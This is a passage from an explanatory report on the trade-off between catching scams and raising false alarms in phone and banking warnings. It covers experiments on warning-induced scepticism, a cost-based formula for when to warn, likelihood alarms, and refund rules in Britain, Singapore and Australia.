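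In an experiment by Katherine Clayton and colleagues (2020), a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. The experiment is closer to a phone warning than a training game is, because people saw only a short notice. A standing message such as "Beware of scams" is also general, so readers can't tell from it which message to doubt.

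*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation made people less likely to believe false claims but more sceptical in general.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), who favour inoculation, then reanalysed 33 of their experiments, with 37,025 participants in all. Their paper, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more sceptical or more credulous overall. Similarly, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a review of 42 studies, found that inoculation lowered the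 credibility of misinformation by about a third of a standard deviation and raised that of real information by about a fifth.

The analysis by Simchon and colleagues is strong evidence, but Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments came from a research group run by proponents of inoculation. If the experiments all used false stories with unrealistically clear signs of being false, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news, and combining more such studies wouldn't correct the error. Stafford is still more inclined to think inoculation works after reading the analysis. He counts the work by Hoes and colleagues as independent evidence against it, but their experiments found that fact-checks, tips and news coverage raised scepticism, and didn't test inoculation games.

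Inoculation may well improve discernment when genuine items lack the tricks it teaches people to notice. This condition is harder to meet for scams than for news. A real fraud alert from a bank is urgent, comes from an authority and asks the customer to act, and a course on scams would list all three as warning signs.

### Genuine calls that go unanswered

Spam labels on incoming calls give a rough idea of the harm outside the laboratory. In the online survey mentioned earlier, 31% of American adults said they had missed an important call because of a mistaken spam label. Google ran this survey itself, though it hired Qualtrics for several others. The answers relied on memory. People who never found out what they had missed couldn't report it, while others may have blamed the label for a call they would have ignored anyway.

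The 34% drop in how often people answer spam-labelled calls, compared with calls from unknown numbers, comes from usage records of the phone app on Pixel phones. Because Google did not assign labels at random, the label may not explain the whole gap. For example, a call from an unfamiliar country might go unanswered with or without a label.

Spam labels are meant to make people answer fewer calls, so the harm they do depends on how many labelled calls are genuine. Suppose people answer 40% of unlabelled calls and a third fewer of the labelled ones, or about 27%. If 50 of 1,000 labelled calls are genuine, the labels cause people to miss about 7 genuine calls and avoid about 130 unwanted ones. Most people would accept that unless one of the missed calls was important, such as a call from a surgeon. Google has not published the share of labelled calls that are genuine, which a proper calculation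 would require.

*International Students and Scams* (2025) describes a student who received many scam texts and thought of reporting every message as junk, but realised this would mean losing the authentic ones.

One way to reduce this problem is to let people find out more before they decide. Google's Call Screen answers unknown calls with an AI voice and shows the user a live transcript. This should help a clinic or courier get through, although Google acknowledges that the feature can only show who the caller claims to be.

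### When the absence of a warning looks like approval

Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that warnings can make people too trusting of whatever carries no warning. They showed more than 5,000 Americans a mix of true and false news headlines and attached warnings to some of the false ones. The warnings modestly lowered belief in those headlines, but people who saw them rated the unmarked headlines as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. The researchers called this the implied truth effect, because readers seem to assume that someone has checked the unmarked headlines.

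In a second experiment, the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. The effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, presumably because readers no longer assumed that an unmarked headline had passed a check. In Clayton and colleagues' experiment, however, tags on particular false headlines did not change belief in the untagged ones.

Some extra trust is reasonable when a detector has checked a message and not flagged it. If 10% of texts from strangers are scams and the detector flags 60% of them, only about 4% of the unflagged texts are scams. But it is a mistake to treat 4% as zero, or to assume that the phone has checked a message when it hasn't. Google's detector skips saved contacts, for example, so it would not check a request for money from a friend's stolen account. A user who has seen red warnings under other texts could easily take the lack of one to mean that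 the request is safe. The experiments on reliance described earlier show a similar tendency to relax when an alarm is silent.

Marking genuine items, as Pennycook and colleagues did, may lead people to trust scams that also get the mark. On Pixel phones, people answer calls with a verified number 20% more often than calls from unknown numbers. The verification system confirms which phone company the call came from and that nobody altered its details on the way, but not that the caller is honest. A scammer can get the highest rating if a careless phone company grants it.

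A similar badge misled another student in *International Students and Scams*, who was looking for a home to rent. Because the listing came from a "verified lister", the student concluded that the person must be genuine. The student changed their mind only after a suspicious phone call, an odd lease and advice from their father and boyfriend.

### Labels and monitors that discredit authentic content

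Provenance labels record where a photo or video came from and how it was edited, to help viewers identify deceptive content. Kevin Feng and colleagues (2023) tested them on 595 people in the United States and Britain. The labels often led people to doubt deceptive images, but some people also disbelieved honest images when the provenance record was incomplete or invalid.

A file's record may be incomplete for an innocent reason, since many apps strip this information during upload. Genuine phone calls can also arrive without a mark, because the American verification system doesn't work on older networks and works poorly for international calls. As people come to expect a mark, an unmarked call from a relative abroad will look more suspicious.

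Scammers could also exploit the doubt. In *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, Ashraf (2026) cites the US standards agency NIST for the finding that broken provenance information lowers trust in authentic content. Ashraf predicts that criminals will deliberately corrupt or imitate provenance labels. The prediction is a hypothesis for future research, and Ashraf offers no data on whether this has happened. A criminal who could make a bank's real messages look doubtful might find it easier to pose as the bank's fraud department.

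A faulty monitor can do the same damage without any attacker. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues (2024) gave Americans fact-checks written by ChatGPT as they judged political headlines. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not improve people's discernment overall. People believed true headlines less when the model had wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when its fact-check was uncertain. Current models make fewer such mistakes. But the experiment shows that catching most falsehoods doesn't guarantee a benefit, because people also follow the monitor when it is wrong about something true.

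### How far do these results apply to scams?

The distinction between discernment and suspicion also applies to scam warnings, as it does to any task of sorting genuine items from false ones. The effect sizes probably don't carry over. In most of these experiments, between a third and two-thirds of the items were false, and participants knew they had to judge them. Ordinary phone users get a far higher share of genuine messages and aren't looking for fraud. Rejecting a true headline also does the reader little immediate harm, whereas ignoring a genuine call can mean a missed job interview or a delayed diagnosis.

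People also judge news partly by their politics. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) treats myside bias, the tendency to accept information that fits one's own views, as a third factor alongside discernment and the overall threshold. Scams rarely involve politics, but they do benefit from what the victim already expects. One of the international students clicked on the link in a fake road-toll notice because they really did have an unpaid toll. A warning about that message would have had to overcome a true belief, and studies of headlines don't test that situation.

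The Kenyan and American studies of scam messages are therefore a better guide than the news studies, but they tested lessons that tell people to be careful with every message, not phone warnings about a single call or text. The SmishX experiment, described earlier, comes closer because it gave people a verdict on each message. They got better at recognising both genuine and phishing messages. But the system told people when a message was safe, which most phone warnings don't do, and its verdicts on genuine messages were all correct.

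DISARM's warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot. But neither that experiment nor the Korean one with simulated calls included a genuine contact, so we can't tell from them whether warnings also lower trust in genuine contacts.

A phone maker could measure this effect by randomly giving users different warning thresholds for a year, as suggested earlier, and counting how often each group answered calls from clinics, banks and other businesses whose identity the company had confirmed. A lower answer rate among people who received more false alarms would show that the warnings were making them miss genuine calls.

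## When should the assistant warn, and how strongly?

An assistant should warn when the loss it expects to prevent is greater than the trouble it expects to cause. A scam can cost thousands of dollars and a false alarm may waste only a few seconds, so this rule favours warning people even when a scam is unlikely. But if false alarms lead people to ignore correct warnings, each false alarm does much more harm than wasting a few seconds, and the assistant should interrupt much less often. The assistant can ease this conflict by responding quietly to weak evidence and forcefully to strong evidence.

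### A threshold for one warning

Suppose a detector gives a call a calibrated probability *p* of being a scam. Whether to warn depends on three other numbers:

- *c* is the cost of a false alarm, such as wasted time or the harm done if the user hangs up on a genuine caller.
- *L* is the loss that a warning prevents if the user heeds it.
- *h* is the chance that the user heeds it.

If the call is a scam, the warning saves *h* × *L* on average. If the call is legitimate, the warning costs *c*. Warning is therefore worthwhile when *p* × *h* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as

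*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h* × *L*)

If a false alarm costs $2, users heed 30% of warnings and a heeded warning saves $2,000, the assistant should warn when the chance of a scam is above 2 / 602, or about 0.3%. Of 300 calls that score right at this threshold, 299 would be legitimate. Some calls would score 60% or 90%, but scams are so rare that most warnings would still be false.

The threshold changes a lot with the inputs, all of which are invented here.

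| Situation | *c* | *h* | *L* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $2 | 30% | $2,000 | 0.3% |
| Users seldom heed the warning | $2 | 5% | $2,000 | 2% |
| An investment scam with a larger loss | $2 | 30% | $10,000 | 0.07% |
| The call may be from a hospital with test results | $200 | 30% | $2,000 | 25% |
| Most targets would escape without a warning | $2 | 30% | $100 | 6% |

The last row matters because published loss figures usually cover only people who paid. *L* should be an average over everyone who gets a correct warning, including those who would have hung up anyway. If one scam call in 20 would have cost the target $2,000 and the rest nothing, the average is $100. *L* also rises during a call, since someone about to make a transfer is much more likely to lose money than someone who has just answered the phone.

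The formula also gives the false-alarm cost that a strict threshold implies. A designer who waits for a 90% probability before warning is treating a false alarm as nine times as costly as *h* × *L*. This puts the cost of a false alarm at $5,400 with the numbers in the first row and $270 with those in the last. Few people would pay that much to avoid a brief interruption, so a strict threshold makes sense only if a false alarm does some further harm.

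### When heeding depends on accuracy

False alarms may also make people less likely to heed later warnings that are correct. The formula treats *h* as fixed, but in the experiments described earlier, many people responded to fewer alarms when more of the alarms were false, especially if they couldn't check whether an alarm was real.

Suppose two detectors each check the same 100,000 calls, of which 100 are scams. The heeding rates in the last two rows are assumptions because nobody has measured them for scam warnings.

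| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 0.05% |
| Correct warnings | 95 | 60 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | about 50 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 2% | 55% |
| Scams stopped if users heed 30% of warnings from either detector | 28.5 | 18 |
| Scams stopped if users heed 5% of A's warnings and 40% of B's | about 5 | 24 |

A catches about 1.6 times as many scams as B, so B stops more scams only if users heed its warnings more than 1.6 times as often as A's. That seems likely when half of B's warnings are correct and hardly any of A's are. But if users check every warning, as most students in the chemical plant experiment did, they could heed A's warnings often enough for A to stop more scams.

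The false alarms also cost users directly. At $2 each, they total about $10,000 for A and $100 for B. If users heed only 5% of A's warnings and each stopped scam saves $2,000, A prevents $9,500 in losses, slightly less than its false alarms cost.

The cost of a false alarm can also include lost trust. Suppose each false alarm makes a user one percentage point less likely to heed one later warning that would save $2,000. That adds $20 to the original $2 cost and raises the threshold from 0.3% to 3.5%. A ten-point drop would raise it to 25%. The right threshold therefore depends heavily on how quickly false alarms reduce trust, which phone makers would have to measure in the kind of long trial described earlier.

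### Two defensible positions

In *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025), Tan, See and Kok argue for accepting more false alarms. They describe an assistant for text chats that uses a "scambot", a language model that imitates scammers, to show the user what a scammer might say next. If the other person's messages keep matching the predictions, the user has reason to be suspicious. In a genuine chat, the predictions look out of place. The assistant also displays a score for how likely a scam is.

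They expect the system to produce more false alarms than missed scams, because telemarketers, salespeople and officials also write from unknown numbers and can sound like scammers. They consider this a reasonable trade-off because a genuine authority with urgent news usually has another way to reach someone, while money sent to a scammer is often gone for good. In the formula, *c* is therefore small and *L* is large. The design may also preserve trust, since users can compare the predictions with the real messages and see when the score is wrong.

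Their experiment doesn't test this trade-off. They asked 78 people to judge eight chats, four of which were scams. Those who saw the predictions and scores judged 95% of the chats correctly, compared with 90% for those who didn't. But the researchers assigned the scores by hand and based the predictions on what the scammers actually said next. Every score was right, so no participant saw a false alarm.

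Google told Android Authority that it put precision first. A designer who does so has to plan for scam callers who dispute the warning. A user who has had two false alarms this month has reason to believe a caller who says the phone often gets this wrong. The alert the reporter eventually triggered came with a siren and strong vibration, which would be hard to tolerate often.

A detector also stops no scams for users who switch it off. Even if users heeded warnings from A and B equally often, B would stop more scams once about 37% of A's users had turned A off. They might do so because they are tired of the warnings, without consciously deciding that the warnings are unreliable.

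Both sides agree that missing a scam is usually worse than raising one false alarm, but they disagree about how much a false alarm weakens the next warning. This may be partly because they have different kinds of alert in mind, since a score beside a text chat is much easier to tolerate than a siren during a phone call.

### Matching the response to the evidence

An assistant that suspects a scam could stay silent, put a quiet note on the screen, interrupt the user or, if it works with a bank, delay a payment. A stronger response stops more scams but does more harm when the call or payment is genuine. The table uses invented figures to show how this tradeoff produces a threshold for each response, again assuming that stopping a scam saves $2,000.

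| Response | Cost if the call is legitimate, including lost trust | Chance of stopping a scam | Best when the probability of a scam is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | $0 | 0% | below 1% |
| Quiet note | $1 | 5% | 1% to 4% |
| Interruption | $22 | 30% | 4% to 12% |
| Payment held for a day | $100 | 60% | above 12% |

Each boundary depends on the extra benefit and extra cost of the stronger response. Interrupting the user costs $21 more than a quiet note if the call is legitimate. If the call is a scam, interrupting is 25 percentage points more likely to stop it, which is worth $500. The boundary is therefore a scam probability of 21 / 521, or 4%. This is slightly higher than the 3.5% found earlier because the quiet note already stops some scams.

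The assistant can also escalate its response as a conversation develops. A caller who claims to be from a bank might justify a quiet note, and a request to move money might justify an interruption. If the user opens the banking app anyway, the bank could hold the payment. Quiet notes work better for messages than for calls, because people on a call often don't see the screen.

Payment holds also catch legitimate payments. Singapore requires banks to block or hold transfers for at least 24 hours when someone is rapidly draining a large balance. In February 2026 Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister and central bank chairman, told Parliament that a substantial number of the transactions banks flag turn out to be legitimate. The hold had already caused some inconvenience, according to Mondo Visione's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework*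 (2026).

The harm can be much greater than the $100 in the table. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports that, according to British payment firms, a held payment can keep a company from paying its staff or disrupt the purchase of a house. Freezing a whole account is even more serious. One consumer group described a woman with very limited mobility who depended on online banking. CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026) reports that when Singapore passed a law in September 2026 letting police have scam accounts disabled, members of parliament worried about innocent people losing access to their money.

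At the other extreme, an assistant could let people ask for a check. Tan and colleagues suggest letting users request an explanation at any point in a chat. An Android Authority reporter complained in 2024 that he couldn't turn on Scam Detection partway through a call that had begun to seem suspicious. A false alarm does less harm when the user asked for an opinion, because it interrupts nothing. False alarms should also make up a smaller share of these warnings, since people mostly ask about calls that already worry them. But a victim who trusts the caller won't ask, so checks on request can only supplement automatic warnings.

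### Showing how likely the danger is

A likelihood alarm shows how likely the danger is, for example with amber for "possible" and red for "likely". Some hospitals instead rank prescribing alerts by severity, meaning how bad the outcome would be. A scam warning could use both, since a 10% chance of losing a pension deserves a stronger warning than a 50% chance of losing $20.

In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms on people who had to do a tracking task while watching a display of four numbers for a signal. A simulated monitor alerted them to how likely a signal was. The researchers found that the alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks, and that the extra information did not necessarily make the work more demanding.

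In 2014, Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared how people doing two tasks at once responded to likelihood alarms and ordinary ones. People trusted the likelihood alarms more, complied with them more and did better on both tasks. When they could check the alarms, checking hurt their other work only with ordinary alarms. Likelihood alarms apparently helped them decide which ones to check.

Other researchers have worried that people will ignore lower-level warnings. Detectors A and B, for example, could be the same model with two thresholds. B's 110 warnings would be red, and the 4,980 extra warnings that A raises would be amber, with only 35 of those correct. If users heed 40% of red warnings and 5% of amber ones, the two levels stop 25.75 scams, compared with 24 for red alone. But if seeing so many amber warnings lowers the response to red ones from 40% to 37%, the gain disappears.

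A narrower amber band would probably work better, because it would leave out the weakest warnings. The wording also has to convey accurately what amber means, because a scammer can point out that the phone shows only "possible", and a victim who wants to believe the caller may take amber as reassurance. A likelihood alarm also can't be more reliable than the probabilities it is based on.

### Should people choose their own threshold?

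Users know things a phone maker doesn't about how much a false alarm would harm them. Someone waiting for a call about a transplant may, for a few weeks, find a false alarm intolerable, while someone who never expects calls from strangers loses almost nothing by being interrupted. A single warning threshold will be too low for the first person and too high for the second.

The phone could let users choose how readily it warns them by describing the consequences, such as "about one false alarm a month" or "about one a year, but more scams get through". The company would need to know its error rates to do this. A sensitivity slider would be a poor way to ask, because few people know how rare scams are or what a setting of "high" would do. Most people will probably keep the default, so the company would still be choosing for them.

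Scammers can exploit any setting that a victim can change during a call. To protect against this, an assistant could let people raise its warning sensitivity immediately but make them wait a day before lowering it. Similarly, according to Mondo Visione, customers of Singapore's banks can lower their transfer limits and use a feature called MoneyLock to set aside money that nobody can reach digitally. People make these choices when calm, and the choices still apply when a caller is creating panic.

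#### Different thresholds for people at higher risk

A company could also lower the threshold for people it considers vulnerable. The formula supports this when a loss would harm them more. *L* should measure harm, so it can be larger for someone who would lose the rent money than for a rich person who would lose the same amount.

Two other differences between people don't justify a lower threshold. If scammers target a person more often, a good detector's probability should already reflect that, and lowering the threshold as well would count the same fact twice. If a person seldom heeds warnings, the formula gives a higher threshold, so they would get fewer warnings. A different response is better for them, such as a payment hold or a call to a relative they have chosen.

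It is also hard to know who is at higher risk. British payment firms have to identify vulnerable customers when deciding on refunds. Frontier Economics found that these customers made 17% of claims overall, but between 2% and 38% at individual firms. The firms have different customers, but they probably also apply the definition of vulnerability differently. One firm said it focused on people who are "not very tech savvy" and on older people with large balances.

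Age may be a poor guide to when or how strongly to warn. Tan and colleagues found that participants under 25 did about 22 percentage points worse on a fake job offer than those aged 25 to 44, though the result was only weakly significant. They also reported that the young participants were far less likely to find the AI's predictions helpful for job scams, and concluded that those who most need help are often least receptive to it. But the standard errors in the paper imply that only one of the 42 people who got the predictions was under 25, so the finding about young people's receptiveness rests on one person's opinion and can't justify a separate threshold for them.

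#### Is this paternalistic?

Extra warnings for older people can be insulting, and they require a company to guess at private matters such as failing memory. A person who sends money to a friend may have to justify it to an AI assistant because of their age. An older customer might reasonably say that they have the right to risk their own savings.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that if someone is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn them, it is right to pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, he thought they should be warned and left to decide. A scam victim resembles the first person, since they don't want to give their money to a thief, but the assistant is rarely certain that there is a thief.

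This supports matching the response to the probability of a scam. A warning, even a false one, leaves the decision with the user. A hold on a payment temporarily overrides the user, so it needs stronger evidence, a time limit and a quick way to object. Judging the evidence about a particular payment is also much less insulting than judging the user by age. If a company does use personal traits, asking permission in advance partly answers this objection, although people tend to misjudge their own vulnerability.

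### Who pays when a scam succeeds

The formula gives different answers for users and companies. A user bears the full loss from a scam and the full nuisance of warnings, while a company counts only the part of the loss that the law makes it pay and the nuisance that drives customers away. Rules on who pays for fraud losses therefore change how often companies want to warn people.

#### Britain

Britain's refund rules, described earlier, give banks a financial reason to prevent scams. The sending and receiving banks split the refund equally, and the victim's bank can subtract up to £100. On a £2,000 scam, each bank would pay £950, or £1,000 if the victim's bank makes no deduction. Each bank's incentive to prevent the scam therefore reflects at most half of the loss.

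Banks appear to have responded to the rules. Of 23 payment firms that described their work to Frontier Economics, about 15 had changed their messages and warnings since April 2023, and eight had introduced or changed payment delays. Six of those eight were among the 12 firms that hadn't refunded victims under an earlier voluntary scheme, so the rules changed their incentives most. These counts are a rough guide because Frontier Economics based them on its own reading of what the firms wrote.

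The evaluation estimated that the rules reduced losses on the payments they cover by about £73 million a year, or 21%. Some of the fraud may have moved to international transfers, which the rules don't cover and where losses rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. Some firms also said they had given other kinds of fraud a lower priority. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reported that losses to scams in which victims authorised the payment rose by 22% in the first half of 2026. That figure comes from the banking industry and may include payments outside the refund rules, so it doesn't show that the rules have stopped working.

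A bank could also use warnings to avoid paying refunds. It can refuse one if a customer ignored a clear warning through gross negligence, so it might lower its threshold for warning customers and then blame those who went ahead. Finextra's *A thought on the PSR’s recent statement on APP reimbursement policy* describes this as a response that might at first seem natural. The Payments Association wrote that firms might be tempted to say that every risky payment is probably a scam.

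Under the Payment Systems Regulator's *Authorised push payment fraud reimbursement* (2023), a warning has to be about the particular payment and convey how likely the bank thinks a scam is, which in effect makes it a likelihood alarm. To refuse reimbursement because the customer was grossly negligent, the bank must prove it, and the customer going ahead after a warning isn't automatic proof. The bank has to consider how certain the warning sounded and whether the victim was under the scammer's influence. It can't use this exception against customers whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.

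Banks seldom succeed in shifting the loss to customers by warning them. Over the first 18 months, they rejected 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care, and they refunded 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). A defensive warning is therefore worth little to a bank, while a warning that stops the payment saves it the whole refund.

Refunds could also make customers careless, since a person who expects to get the money back has less reason to heed a warning. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) reports that the evaluation found no evidence of this on a significant scale. The regulator points to the low share of claims that banks reject as a sign that people are still cautious, but this is weak evidence because banks must meet a high standard to reject a claim.

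#### Singapore

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect in December 2024 and covers phishing, in which scammers trick people into giving up their login details. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) describes it as a "waterfall" in which banks are assessed first, then phone companies. Under the 2023 proposal, victims would bear the full loss if both had done their duties, according to Mothership's *S'pore banks & telcos may have to share losses of scams* (2023). These duties include alerting customers to outgoing transfers.

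This framework rewards a bank for sending the required alerts, whether or not anyone acts on them, so a bank that has met its duties gains less from a better warning than a British bank does. It also leaves out most scams, because victims usually make the transfers themselves. They did so in 79% of Singapore's scam cases in the first half of 2025 and in more than 80% a year later, according to Chris Banks's *Banks cannot fight modern scams with fragmented data* (2026).

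An ignored warning can also count against the victim. CNA's *Man lost S$3,800 in card phishing scam after clicking on TikTok ad* (2026) reports that a tribunal found a man grossly negligent for ignoring several warnings and notifications from his bank, and made him bear the loss. If other tribunals follow this reasoning, banks will have a reason to protect themselves by sending more alerts. Customers would then receive more of the routine messages that people learn to ignore, and would be blamed for ignoring them.

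A bank that can see suspicious activity at the receiving end of a transfer should be able to catch the same share of scams while bothering customers with fewer false alarms. Singapore's central bank plans to begin a study in early 2027 for an AI system that would detect scams across banks (Zaidi, 2026, *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks*).

#### Australia

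Australia's Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It lets the government designate industries, and the first candidates are banks, phone companies and some digital platforms. Companies in designated industries must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Those that don't can face fines of around A$50 million, and victims can seek compensation from them, though refunds aren't guaranteed.

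The effect on warnings depends largely on what counts as a reasonable step, which the law leaves partly to detailed codes for each industry. A company that fears a fine may warn more often to show that it tried. The law also protects companies from lawsuits over temporarily blocking suspicious activity while they investigate, as long as they act in good faith and proportionately. This reduces the company's legal risk from a false alarm, but not the harm to the customer whose payment it blocks.

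#### Phone makers and the missing figures

None of these three systems makes a company refund a victim simply because its phone failed to flag a call, so a phone maker still risks more by annoying users than by missing scams. The British banks' trade association is asking for stronger duties on technology and phone companies. About two-thirds of the scams in which victims authorise a payment begin on technology platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026).

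Regulators who want to shift more of the burden need to know how this would affect genuine calls and payments, and so far they don't. Frontier Economics could not estimate how much extra trouble the British rules had caused, because banks did not supply comparable figures for false alarms or delayed legitimate payments. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to consult in December 2026 on changes to the rules, including the data that banks must report, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026). The roadmap doesn't mention false alarms.
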